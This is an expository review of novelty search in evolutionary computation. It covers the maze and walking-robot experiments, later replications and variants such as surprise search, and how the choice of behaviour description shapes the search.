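# Rewarding novelty instead of the goal: when a proxy finds better solutions than the true objective

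## Novelty search and the claim that a proxy can beat the goal

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm, a program that finds solutions by repeatedly copying candidates, varying them at random and selecting among them. Most evolutionary algorithms select the candidates that come closest to a goal, but novelty search selects those that behave least like anything the run has produced so far, regardless of how close they are to the goal. On some problems it still reaches the goal more often than a search that pursues the goal directly. In the best-known case, a simulated robot had to get through a maze with dead ends. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in three.

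Novelty serves here as a proxy, a quantity that the designer rewards in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designer wants the search to achieve, and people finally judge the results by it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) reported that rewarding novelty instead produced better results. Goodhart's law would lead one to expect worse results, since it holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The paper closes with the advice that to achieve your highest goals "you must be willing to abandon them". The mechanism behind this apparent paradox is fairly ordinary, and a few lines of arithmetic can show most of it.

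### Evolutionary search, neuroevolution and NEAT

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, often a few hundred. Each has a genome, a list of numbers or some other encoding from which the program builds the candidate. The program scores every candidate, lets the high scorers reproduce, and makes the offspring slightly different from their parents, either by altering genes at random (mutation) or by mixing the genes of two parents (crossover). It repeats this for hundreds of generations. The score that decides which candidates reproduce is the search signal. In objective-based search, this signal measures progress towards the true objective, and researchers call it fitness. The textbook chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity* explains that the population starts widely spread and gradually gathers around the highest-scoring regions. This focuses the search where it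 should be, but it can happen too early. Crossing two nearly identical parents produces little new, so once the whole population is nearly identical, only mutation can produce different candidates.

In neuroevolution the candidates are artificial neural networks, webs of simple units with weighted connections between them. A network turns sensor readings into actions, for instance a robot's distance readings into steering and driving forces. The search needs only a single score for the whole attempt, not the right action for each moment. Very different genomes can produce the same behaviour. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) point out in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* that a genome can list a network's three hidden units (the units between inputs and outputs) in six different orders, and all six networks compute the same function. Conversely, a small genetic change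 can make a robot turn left instead of right. A genetically varied population may therefore all behave the same way, so anyone who wants a search to produce variety has to decide whether that means genetic or behavioural variety.

The original novelty search experiments used NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), a method for evolving neural networks. Stanley and Miikkulainen designed it to start with the smallest possible networks, which connect every input directly to the outputs and have no hidden units. Mutations then adjust the weights and occasionally add structure, either by linking two unconnected units or by splitting an existing connection with a new unit. In a split, the connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, to change the network's behaviour as little as possible. Each new gene gets a serial number, which its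 descendants keep. When two networks of different shapes mate, NEAT lines up the genes with matching numbers to avoid scrambling them.

NEAT also divides the population into species. It measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E and D count the genes that only one of the two has (E those newer than anything in the other genome, D the rest), W is the average difference in weight across the genes they share, N is the size of the larger genome, and the three constants set the relative importance of the terms. Similar genomes form a species, and the members of a species have to split their fitness among themselves, which keeps any one species from taking over. The reason for all this bookkeeping is that a new unit or connection usually makes a network worse at first. Without protection it would die out before evolution had time to tune it. NEAT therefore already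 contains a partial remedy for the trouble that novelty search addresses, and Lehman and Stanley ran it with identical settings under both search signals.

### Deception and stepping stones

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers straight out doesn't free them. Getting free requires pushing them together first, which looks like getting more stuck. In Lehman and Stanley's terms, pushing inward is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which a search can reach the solution, whether or not it scores well. A search that measured freedom by the gap between the fingers would keep pulling, because pushing inward would lower the score. This is deception, the condition in which following the objective's score leads away from the solution.

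The same problem arises when simulated two-legged robots learn to walk. Early in the search, the robots fall over. If the score is distance travelled, those that topple furthest score best. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls on the spot scores badly, even though walking requires rhythm.

One could object that these are just bad scores, and this seems right. Someone who understood the finger trap would reward slack in the weave, and someone with a map of the maze would measure distance along the corridors instead of straight through the walls. Either score would remove the deception, so deception depends on both the score and the problem. Lehman and Stanley answer that a designer can write the better score only if they already know the stepping stones, which is less likely the more ambitious the goal is.

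The reply also changes the puzzle. In the maze, straight-line distance to the goal is itself a rough proxy for progress, so novelty there beats another proxy. The walking result is harder to square with common sense, because the designers wanted and rewarded distance walked, yet on average got less of it than when they rewarded novelty.

How often deception occurs is harder to settle, partly because of how people define it. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition concerned small blocks of genes that mislead the search when crossover combines them. Lehman and Stanley use the term more loosely, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. This makes it true by definition that objective-based search fails on deceptive problems. The substantive claims are that such problems are common and that novelty search does better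 on them. Researchers already disagreed about the first claim in the early 1990s, when some thought the importance of deception was overrated and Whitley concluded that every challenging problem involves some deception.

### The algorithm

Novelty search leaves the machinery of NEAT in place and replaces the fitness score. For each new candidate the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the candidate and records a behaviour description, a list of numbers for what the candidate did. In the maze the list has two entries, the coordinates of the spot where the robot stood when time ran out. All the possible descriptions together make up the behaviour space.
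2. It compares the description with those of the current population and those in an archive, a stored record of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance to the k nearest of them.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, ρmin, the program adds the description to the archive.
4. Selection goes on as usual, except that the most novel candidates reproduce instead of the fittest.
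5. The program checks whether the candidate meets the goal, which in the maze meant finishing within five units of it. If so, the run ends.

In symbols, the novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and dist is whatever measure of behavioural difference suits the task. (The two original papers print the sum as starting from i = 0, which would add up k + 1 distances. The textbook chapter starts it from 1, which is surely what they meant.) A candidate in a crowded part of the behaviour space scores low, and a candidate in an empty part scores high.

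Lehman and Stanley (2008) chose their settings by trial and error in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They used k = 15 and an initial threshold of 3.0. The program lowered the threshold by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations passed without an addition to the archive, and raised it by 20 per cent if there were more than four additions in that span. Every candidate also had a 0.1 per cent chance of entering the archive regardless of its score. The archive is meant to prevent backtracking. Without it, the population could leave a region and later be rewarded again for returning to it.

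### A worked example

Suppose that k = 2, that earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and that the goal, at (3.5, 0), lies behind a wall. Candidate A drives along the same line until the wall stops it at (2.5, 0). Candidate B turns away from the line and ends at (0, 3).

The two nearest past endpoints to A are (2, 0) and (1, 0), at distances of 0.5 and 1.5, so A has a novelty of 1.0. The two nearest to B are (0, 0) and (1, 0), at distances of 3 and √10, or about 3.16, so B has a novelty of about 3.08. In a straight line, A is 1.0 from the goal and B is √21.25, or about 4.61, from it.

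| Endpoint | Novelty (higher wins) | Distance to goal (lower wins) |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (2.5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, at (0, 3) | 3.08 | 4.61 |
| The goal, at (3.5, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |

Objective-based search keeps A and novelty search keeps B. If the route round the wall starts on B's side, novelty search has kept a parent whose offspring could get past the wall, while objective-based search has kept a robot that is stopped at it.

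Once B is in the archive, robots that end near it score lower. A robot that ends at (0, 3.2) would have scored about 3.28 before and now scores 1.7. A robot that carries on to (3, 3) still scores about 3.08, so selection now favors going further along the detour. That robot is 3.04 from the goal, still three times as far away as A. Objective-based search would have had to accept a worse score twice in a row to get there.

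A high novelty score does not mean that a robot is closer to the goal. A robot at (0, −3) scores exactly what B does, even if the only thing there is a closed room. As the last row of the table shows, a robot that reached the goal would score 2.0, less than B. The search signal does not favour the solution, so only the goal check in step 5 identifies it.

Lehman and Stanley argue that the search does not wander for ever because, although the number of genomes may be endless, walls and physics often keep the number of distinguishable behaviours manageable. Once robots have run into all the nearby walls, only those that steer can reach new endpoints. Once they have fallen over in every easy way, they have to stay upright a little longer to do something new. NEAT also starts with tiny networks and enlarges them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley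 extended the argument to checkers. They conjectured, without an experiment, that a beginner who always loses to a world-class opponent could try losing in different ways until the ways ran out. This looks doubtful, because there are very many ways to lose at checkers and the computing budget may well run out first. They were more careful in their 2011 paper, which gives pattern classification as an example of a task with no walls or physics to keep the space of behaviours small.

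### Guiding the search, picking the result, stopping the run

"Abandoning the objective" meant only that the objective no longer guided the search. A measure can guide a search by determining which candidates reproduce, but it can also pick the final result from everything the run has produced, or stop the run. In the maze, novelty guided the search, while distance to the goal determined when the run stopped. Distance therefore also picked the result, since the robot that ended the run was the solution. The walking task has no finish line, and there Lehman and Stanley used the true objective to pick the result, judging each run by its furthest walker.

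So the true objective can be a poor way to guide the search and still be the right way to test its results. Without that test, novelty search would produce many unusual robots and no way to tell whether any of them had solved the maze. Lehman and Stanley also note that novelty search doesn't tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and they suggest using an objective-based search to tune its best results.

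The behaviour description also brings in some knowledge of the goal. The two researchers described a maze robot by where it ended up because the task was to reach a place. If they had described it by, say, how many times its wheels turned, the formula would have been the same but the search would have been quite different.

### What novelty is a proxy for

Novelty is a bad proxy for the stated goal. In the example above, it ranks the goal below a detour, and it would rank the goal even lower after a few robots had ended near it.

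Lehman and Stanley make a much weaker claim, that novelty can serve "as a proxy for stepping stones". Novelty need not point towards the solution. The search only has to find useful intermediates often enough among the new things it tries, and keep them. Even this can fail, as in an experiment by Meyerson and Miikkulainen that the textbook chapter describes. Points evolve on a rectangle marked with claw-shaped regions. Fitness rises along each toe of a claw, and the search reaches the next, better claw by combining points from the tips of the toes. Neither fitness alone nor novelty alone did much better than random search, but a method that looked for novelty across the whole space and high fitness locally did. The stepping stones in that problem were fit as well as new, and a pure novelty signal does not distinguish the tip of a toe from its base.

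The remaining possibility is that novelty stands in for interestingness, meaning how much an observer judges a thing worth attention or further work. Robots in mazes are weak evidence for this, because it is a claim about observers. Novelty search can continue in a maze long after a robot has reached the goal, producing more robots that stop in slightly different places. These robots are new by the formula, but Lehman and Stanley write that the result is "underwhelming" to a human observer. Novelty could therefore be a bad measure of interest even if the evidence shows that it is a good source of stepping stones.

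### Where the idea came from

Selecting for interestingness came before novelty search. Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, ran a website called Picbreeder with colleagues. Visitors chose the computer-generated pictures they liked, and the site bred variations from those. UCF's *Dr. Ken Stanley and the Myth of the Objective (Part II)* (2015) describes how Stanley started from another visitor's picture of an alien face, hoping to breed more alien faces, and ended up with a car. Stanley credits that car with the whole theory. The team later found in the site's records that almost all of the best pictures came from people who had not been trying to make them. A much-admired skull descended from pictures that looked like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop on water and a mask.

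The pattern among visitors is only suggestive, because few of them may have had a particular picture in mind, or those who did may have given up and published nothing. A follow-up experiment by Brian Woolley and Stanley is better evidence. They ran an automated search that rewarded resemblance to the finished skull, and according to the textbook chapter, the results missed most of the details. This is a clear case of deception, but it does not yet support rewarding novelty, because the visitors who bred the skull chose images that appealed to them, whereas novelty search selects by a distance formula.

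Lehman and Stanley published the algorithm in 2008 at a conference on artificial life. Many researchers in that field study open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a final target. The 2008 paper reported the maze experiment, and their longer 2011 article added the walking robot and more maze tests. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers, Stanley and Lehman (2015) apply the argument to science funding, education and the way people plan their lives.

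The book accepts objectives for modest aims, where the goal is about one stepping stone away. For ambitious aims, it argues that the stepping stones do not resemble the goal, so a measure of progress is misleading. It concludes that the best course is to have no objective and collect whatever seems to open up new possibilities. Novelty "is a rough shortcut for identifying interestingness", according to a passage reproduced in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. In a review titled *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, the mathematician Hersh (2015) welcomes the thesis but adds that practical or theoretical importance also makes a result interesting.

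Much of the book's case rests on the history of inventions. Early computers used vacuum tubes, and the people who developed vacuum tubes were not thinking about computers. The host in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130* objects that there were other ways to build computers, using gears or electromechanical relays. Stanley reasonably replies that nearly all of those would have looked just as unpromising from the start. The examples may also be biased by hindsight, since nobody compiles a list of the curiosities that led nowhere. And they do not show people working without objectives. Microwave ovens came out of the magnetron, but engineers used the magnetron to drive radar, which was a definite objective. The book partly concedes this when it allows that individuals may each pursue a goal as long as the system as a whole has no single one. That thesis is more defensible than having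 no objective at all, but it differs from what the maze experiment tested, where one formula for novelty guided the entire population.

The experiment also had advantages that a research funder lacks. Each maze run could test up to 250,000 robots, each failure took almost no computing time, and the program could immediately detect when a robot succeeded.

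## Experiments with evolved robots: novelty against distance to the goal

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two simulated robots, one that drives through a maze and one that walks on two legs. Within each experiment, they changed only the reward.

### The maze

The maze robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors, which work as a compass pointing to the goal. The robot can therefore sense the direction of the goal even under novelty search.

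There were two maps. On the medium map, dead ends lead close to the goal, and a robot can beat them only by weaving part of the way along a more difficult route. On the hard map, the search has to explore regions that score much worse than the dead ends before it can find the way through. Objective-based search scored each robot by

f = b − d

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Novelty search used the same final position as its behaviour description, so neither score took any account of the route.

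A third version gave every robot a random score, which in effect chose the parents at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on each map, with a population of 250 robots and a limit of 250,000 evaluations. Each evaluation was one robot's attempt at the maze.

| | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium map, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
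| Medium map, average evaluations to solve | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Hard map, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage of the paper gives objective-based search four successes on the hard map instead of three. The conclusion is the same either way.)

On the medium map, distance to the goal was a useful signal. Selecting for it solved every run, while random selection solved only about half. Novelty search still needed only a third as many evaluations as distance did. On the hard map, selecting for distance did no better than random selection. If the misleading score had been the only problem, dropping it should have been enough and random selection would have done well, but it solved only four runs. So novelty search's 39 successes came from rewarding new endpoints, and not just from dropping the misleading score.

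A loss of genetic variety does not seem to explain why objective-based search failed, because NEAT's division into species protected that variety under all the rewards. The behaviour of the distance-guided robots still converged. In Lehman and Stanley's plots of typical runs, their endpoints bunch around the dead ends, while those of the novelty-guided robots spread fairly evenly through the maze.

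### The walking robot

The walking robot was a harder test. It was also less artificial, because many researchers had already worked on two-legged walking. The robot has hips that move in two directions, knees that bend backwards like a bird's, and no torso to act as a counterweight. Its network has only two inputs, one per foot, indicating whether that foot is touching the ground. Each attempt ends after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot falls.

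Objective-based search rewarded the square of the distance travelled. For novelty search, Lehman and Stanley recorded how far the robot's centre of mass had moved from the start, in two directions, at the end of every second, which gave a list of 30 numbers. If the robot fell, they filled the rest of the list with the position where it fell.

Across 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-based search, which rewarded distance. The best single robot travelled 13.7 metres under novelty search and 6.8 metres under objective-based search. Only three of the 50 objective-based runs produced a robot that got past four metres. In 80 per cent of the novelty runs the robot found a rhythmic, oscillating gait, while more than 40 per cent of the objective-based runs settled on lunging gaits of fewer than four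 steps.

Novelty gave better results on average, but they varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for the goal-based search. A single run with novelty would therefore be riskier.

This experiment is weaker than the maze experiment in two ways. Lehman and Stanley report no random-selection runs for it, so it can't separate the benefit of seeking novelty from the benefit of ignoring distance. Also, the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while the distance score used only the start and the finish. Lehman and Stanley reply that distance could not have used the extra readings without favouring a particular style of walking. That's a reasonable defence of the design, but the rewards still differed in both what they favoured and which readings they used, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

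Novelty search also found smaller networks than objective-based search. Its solutions averaged 24.6 connections against 66.7 on the medium maze, and 87.5 against 272.9 in the walking task. Lehman and Stanley take this as a sign that novelty search makes better use of added complexity. Some of the gap in the maze may instead be because NEAT adds structure over the course of a run, and the objective-based runs took three times as long to finish.

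### Repeating the maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley report that J.-B. Mouret replicated the maze experiment in 2009 with an algorithm that had no genetic diversity protection and did not start from minimal networks. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), at the University of Malta, ran a larger re-test in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, running each method 100 times on the two original maps and on two harder ones. For the original maps, they kept NEAT and the original settings, except that they stopped after 75,000 evaluations. The limit for the harder maps was 250,000.

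They also tried a new reward, surprise, which is the distance between what a robot does and what the program predicted. To make its predictions, the program groups the endpoints of each generation into clusters, draws a line from each cluster's centre two generations ago to its centre one generation ago, and extends it by one more step. Robots that end far from the predicted points score well. Like novelty, surprise does not depend on where the goal is.

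| Map and shortest route | Distance to goal | Novelty | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 240 units | 48,186 | 19,814 | 16,084 |
| Hard, 360 units | 73,643 | 28,493 | 23,566 |
| Very hard, 442 units | never solved | 115,600 | 76,261 |
| Extremely hard, 552 units | never solved | 178,045 | 154,794 |

The figures are average numbers of evaluations, and they seem to include failed runs at their full allowance, which would explain why distance-based search averages so close to 75,000 on the hard map. Novelty search solved that map in 93 runs out of 100, the very hard one in 85 and the extremely hard one in 48. Surprise search solved them in 99, 99 and 67.

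So the original result holds up well when other researchers test it. Gravina and colleagues also saw where objective-based search went wrong on the hard map. Very early in the run, its best robots were on average about 40 units from the goal, and they stayed there, stuck in a dead end.

The success of surprise search suggests that novelty's particular formula isn't essential, but not every reward that ignores the goal works. When Gravina and colleagues replaced the predictions with random points in the maze, the method did badly on every map and never solved the two hardest. Surprise search evolved much larger networks than novelty search (about 158 connections against 42 on the extremely hard map) and still succeeded in more runs, so compact networks are unlikely to explain why these methods work.

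For each map, Gravina and colleagues picked the best of about two dozen settings for surprise but the best of only six for novelty. This extra tuning makes the lead of surprise over novelty less certain than the lead of both over distance.

Herel, Zogatova and colleagues in Prague changed more of the set-up in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022). They replaced NEAT with a fixed-size network, mutated its weights with random noise and kept the best tenth of each generation. They did 50 runs per method. On the medium map, every run succeeded, in an average of 10.4 generations when novelty was rewarded and 17.6 when distance was. On the hard map, 23 of the novelty runs succeeded and none of the distance runs did. On a still harder map of their own, the counts were 14 and zero.

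Novelty search still did better than searching for the goal, but it succeeded in 23 of 50 runs, compared with 39 of 40 earlier. The lack of NEAT is an obvious possible cause, although the simple network was faster than NEAT on the medium map. Herel and colleagues also gave their robot fewer sensors and a different way of moving, so it is hard to say what caused the drop. How often novelty search succeeds depends a good deal on the rest of the setup.

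A rival reward used "sugars" scattered at random over the maze, each credited only to the first robot that reached it. This reward solved the hard map in 35 runs and needs neither an archive nor a distance formula. Robots still had to go where others had not been to earn credit, but the method did not require a definition of novelty.

Herel and colleagues also showed that a robot can solve the maze without being able to navigate. They removed all the robot's sensors and evolved it again with sugar rewards. It still reached the goal by memorising a sequence of moves, though on the medium map this took 96.1 generations instead of 11.7. They note that these blind robots would fail completely from a slightly different start. Lehman and Stanley stress that they were searching for a network that can navigate, not for a path, but there is rather little difference between the two when the maze and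 the starting point never change.

### Were the tasks chosen to deceive?

Lehman and Stanley say they chose mazes with dead ends near the goal because they wanted a task in which scoring robots by distance to the goal misleads the search. A sceptic could fairly object that they designed the task to make objective-based search fail and then reported that it failed.

Despite the trap, the experiment shows that rewarding the goal can be the reason for missing it. Only the reward differed, so it caused the difference in results, at least on those maps. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because forty runs on one maze give good evidence only about that maze. The walking task helps a little, because nobody designed it to be deceptive. But Lehman and Stanley left out the aids that other researchers normally give such robots, such as enforced symmetry or an easier starting task, and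 most of those aids exist to reduce deception.

The harder maps in the re-tests have the same problem. Their designers deliberately added dead ends and winding passages, and Gravina and colleagues lengthened the robots' time limit so that at least one method would perform reasonably. In a student report, *Competition Between Objective and Novelty Search on a Deceptive Task*, Evers and Rubayo built a far more deceptive task after their earlier attempts to recreate the effect had disappointed them. The report is weak evidence about novelty search, but it shows how deceptive tasks could become overrepresented in a literature.

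Randomly generated mazes are a better test. Gravina and colleagues made 60 by dividing an empty square with a wall that had a gap at a random place, then dividing each part the same way. They ran each method 50 times on every maze, this time without retuning the settings. Novelty had more successes than distance on 40 per cent of the mazes, fewer on 15 per cent, and the same number on the other 45 per cent. It needed 76,225 evaluations on average, about a tenth fewer than the 84,398 for distance. On the medium map, where a person had placed the dead ends, novelty had needed less than half as many evaluations as distance.

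Distance to the goal was also a good signal on many of these mazes. It outperformed random selection on 78 per cent of them and never did worse, whereas the two had performed equally on Lehman and Stanley's hard map. Novelty and surprise failed most often on the same mazes as distance did. Much of what made a maze difficult affected every method, so a low success rate for objective-based search does not by itself indicate that novelty would do better.

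Even this sample isn't neutral, because Gravina and colleagues chose the number of walls to exclude mazes that every method solved quickly and mazes that none could solve. Random mazes are a fairer test than hand-made ones, but they still cover only one kind of task.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) ran a bigger test of this kind with genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs instead of neural networks. The programs could turn left, turn right, move forward, and check for a wall ahead or for the goal roughly ahead. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes, four for each shortest-route length from about 10 to 100 squares, and ran novelty, distance and random selection ten times on each maze. Novelty selection solved significantly more mazes than either of the others and gained more from extra generations.

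However, all three methods got worse as the routes got longer, and they reliably solved hardly any mazes with a shortest route above 80 squares. This is in tension with the advice to abandon your highest goals in order to achieve them. The experiment suggests that objectives become a poorer guide as they become more ambitious, but novelty also became a poorer guide. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search has difficulty reaching specific ambitious goals from a random start.

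### Beyond mazes

Results are mixed on tasks other than mazes. Herel and colleagues tried seven simplified Atari-style video games, with the game's own score as the objective. Novelty search did much better in Freeway (49 against 16) and Montezuma's Revenge (22 against 0), while rewarding the score did much better in Breakout (13 against 5) and Space Invaders (43 against 14). They point out that the scores in Breakout and Space Invaders have no obvious traps, so the better results from rewarding the score there fit the deception account. However, they inferred this pattern from the results, and it is based on only a few games.

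The results are less clear for the artificial ant, a standard test for genetic programming. A program steers a simulated ant that sees only the square in front of it and has to eat as much food as it can along a broken trail. In *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) found that novelty search beat ordinary fitness-based search on both this task and a deceptive maze, and with smaller programs. A student at Dalhousie University got the opposite result the same year.

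Doucette (2010), in *Novelty-Based Fitness Measures in Genetic Programming*, used the Santa Fe Trail, a grid of 32 by 32 squares with 89 pieces of food. Doucette ran each method 500 times, with 1,000 programs and 50 generations per run, and picked the program that ate the most food at the end of each run, whichever reward had guided the search. Programs from the runs that rewarded food ate 10 and 13 per cent more than those from two versions of novelty search, which differed in whether the archive had a fixed size.

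Novelty search can lose even when a task is deceptive. Doucette chose the trail partly because it is deceptive. An ant that leaves the trail to grab nearby food scores well at first but then can't find its way back.

Doucette's measure of novelty may be part of the reason. It listed the pieces of food in the order each ant ate them, then counted the positions at which two lists differed. Two ants that ate the same food in the same order, but one place out of step, would look entirely different, so trivial changes could score as highly novel. Doucette recognises this flaw, and also suggests that novelty might produce worse partial solutions yet reach a perfect one sooner. These runs can't settle that possibility, because no method produced a perfect ant.

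Doucette then tested the winning programs on 100 new trails of the same type. The programs evolved for food were more closely fitted to the original trail, and the amount they collected fell the most, by 31 per cent, compared with 21 and 27 per cent for the two versions of novelty search. The novelty-search programs had a smaller drop mainly because they had collected less food on the original trail. On the new trails, the programs evolved for food still collected more than the two novelty versions, by 3 and 6 per cent.

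## What happens when the definition of "new" is changed

Novelty search rewards whatever the behaviour description records as different, so Doucette's ants could earn a high novelty score for a trivial change. Changing the description can therefore redirect the search even when the robot, the task and the novelty formula stay the same. Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this with several variations on the hard map. In the standard version, which described behaviour by the robot's final position, successful runs took an average of 35,109 evaluations.

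### Taking away the walls

In one variation, Lehman and Stanley kept the description but removed two of the maze's walls, so that a robot could drive out into unlimited empty space. In 100 runs each, novelty search solved this version five times and objective-based search twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outside the maze, a robot can always end somewhere new by setting off at a slightly different angle, which takes no skill at following corridors.

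Lehman and Stanley correctly point out that objective-based search did no better in the open maze. But novelty search had solved the closed maze almost every time, so most of its success depended on the walls. Treating every endpoint outside the maze as the same behavior might have helped, but the designer would have to know that nothing useful lies outside.

### Longer and coarser descriptions

Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per attempt, which gave descriptions of up to 400 numbers. They found no significant loss of performance, even though longer descriptions allow many more possible behaviours. They suggest this is because NEAT's small early networks seldom produce erratic behaviour.

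A simpler reason may be that a robot can't jump across the maze between two readings, so 400 numbers from one drive vary much less freely than 400 unrelated numbers would. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, make this point about groups of simulated robots, whose descriptions had 50 or 100 numbers. The behaviours the robots could reach filled only a small part of the behaviour space.

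Long descriptions could still cause trouble elsewhere. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) warn in *BR-NS* that in spaces with many dimensions, the nearest and farthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, which makes distance a poor measure of novelty. They add that most behaviour spaces in the literature have fewer than eight dimensions, so researchers have little experience with long descriptions. Their method uses neither neighbours nor an archive. A fixed random network turns each description into a set of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce those numbers for behaviours the search has already found. A behaviour counts as new if the second network makes a large error on it.

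Lehman and Stanley also made the description coarser. They laid a grid over the maze and gave the same description to all robots that finished in the same square. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with only four squares, and ran the search 40 times with each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search much. It was slowest with the four-by-four grid, where it needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the standard figure. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations.

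Surprisingly, dividing the maze into a grid did little harm, even though the program then treats all robots in the same square alike. Selection still favours a robot that strays into a new square, and the grid still separates distant parts of the maze. A shorter memory also did little harm. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, all 40 runs succeeded, in 38,324 evaluations on average.

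Using fitness itself as the description hurt performance much more. The program now recorded only how far each robot finished from the goal, and rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. Robots that finished at the same distance counted as the same, even if they were in different parts of the maze. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, which was still better than rewarding short distances did.

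Lehman and Stanley conclude that lumping behaviours together does harm when it hides stepping stones. They also advise lumping together behaviours that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective. Both points seem right, but they don't help a designer much, because a stepping stone is usually hard to recognise until the search has succeeded.

### Which differences matter

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) argue in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that a description should treat two genomes as the same when they have the same potential. They measure potential by the descendant fitness probability, the chance that a genome will have a descendant with a given fitness after a given number of generations. Their definition allows mutation but not crossover, because with crossover this probability would depend on the rest of the population and would change during the run.

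Let Gₙ(x, y) be the chance that genome x has y as its descendant after n generations. For n = 0, this is 1 if x and y are the same genome and 0 if they are not. For later generations,

Gₙ(x, y) = Σ Gₙ₋₁(x, z) × Pr(z → y)

where the sum runs over all possible genomes z, and Pr(z → y) is the chance that mutation turns z into y in one step. The descendant fitness probability is then

Dₙ(x, f) = Σ Gₙ(x, y)

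where the sum runs over all genomes y that have fitness f.

Kistemaker and Whiteson illustrate this with a four-by-four grid in which each square is a genome. The goal is at (3, 3), and a square's fitness is 6 minus the number of steps from it to the goal. A child is equally likely to stay on its parent's square or to move one square up, down, left or right, within the grid. The squares (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1) all have a fitness of 2. A parent at (0, 2) has four possible children, two of which have a fitness of 3, so D₁ for a fitness of 3 is 1/2. By symmetry, it is also 1/2 for (2, 0). A parent at (1, 1) has five possible children, two of which have a fitness of 3, so its D₁ is 2/5, even though all three squares are equally fit.

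Any two genomes then stand in one of four relations:

| | Different descriptions | Same description |
|---|---|---|
| **Different prospects** | Behavioural discrimination | Strong behavioural aliasing |
| **Same prospects** | Behavioural overdiscrimination | Weak behavioural aliasing |

Overdiscrimination is wasteful because the search explores from both genomes when either would do. Kistemaker and Whiteson therefore predict that merging such pairs, which turns overdiscrimination into weak aliasing, will make the search more efficient. Merging genomes with different prospects is riskier. The researchers predict that it can help only if the genomes' descriptions were clearly different before the merge and their prospects are at least similar. If the descriptions were already close, the search was treating the genomes as near-duplicates, so merging them saves little.

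### Folding the grid

To test these predictions, Kistemaker and Whiteson used a 100-by-100 grid and a simple evolutionary algorithm in place of NEAT. Each genome consisted of four points that started in one corner, but only the first point mattered, and it had to reach the opposite corner. They did 70 runs for each description and stopped a run after two million evaluations.

When the description contained only the relevant point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. When it also contained two irrelevant points, 21 of the 70 runs failed, and with all three, 29 failed. A run could keep finding new arrangements of the irrelevant points without moving the relevant one closer to its corner.

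The description of the single point was still partly redundant, because the grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from the start to the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson folded the grid along that line, giving each square the same description as its mirror image. The average number of evaluations fell to 27,427.

They then folded it along the other diagonal. This produced exactly as many possible behaviours, but only six of the 70 runs succeeded, because this fold placed the goal corner on top of the starting corner. A point past the middle of the grid had the same description as one nearer the start, and the goal looked like the most familiar place. So the improvement from the correct fold can't have come just from having fewer behaviours to explore.

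Grouping neighbouring squares never made the search faster, as Kistemaker and Whiteson had predicted, and it slowed the search once the groups became larger than a typical mutation. With mutations of up to three squares, for example, groups two squares wide did not slow the search significantly, but groups five squares wide did. Inside a large group, the search is random until a mutation carries a point out. This may also explain why Lehman and Stanley's four-by-four grid was slow.

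The evidence that merged genomes need similar prospects is weaker when the differences are small. Kistemaker and Whiteson added a wall to a smaller grid, which gave some mirror-image squares different prospects. When they merged only the squares beyond the wall's influence, the search took less than half as much effort. Merging the affected squares as well raised the effort slightly, but the results varied so much between runs that the increase could have been due to chance.

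### The star maze

Nobody can calculate descendant fitness probability for a realistic task. Kistemaker and Whiteson acknowledge that the calculation would require knowing the fitness of every genome, which would make the search unnecessary. When they moved on to mazes and NEAT, they had to assume that robots with similar final positions have similar prospects.

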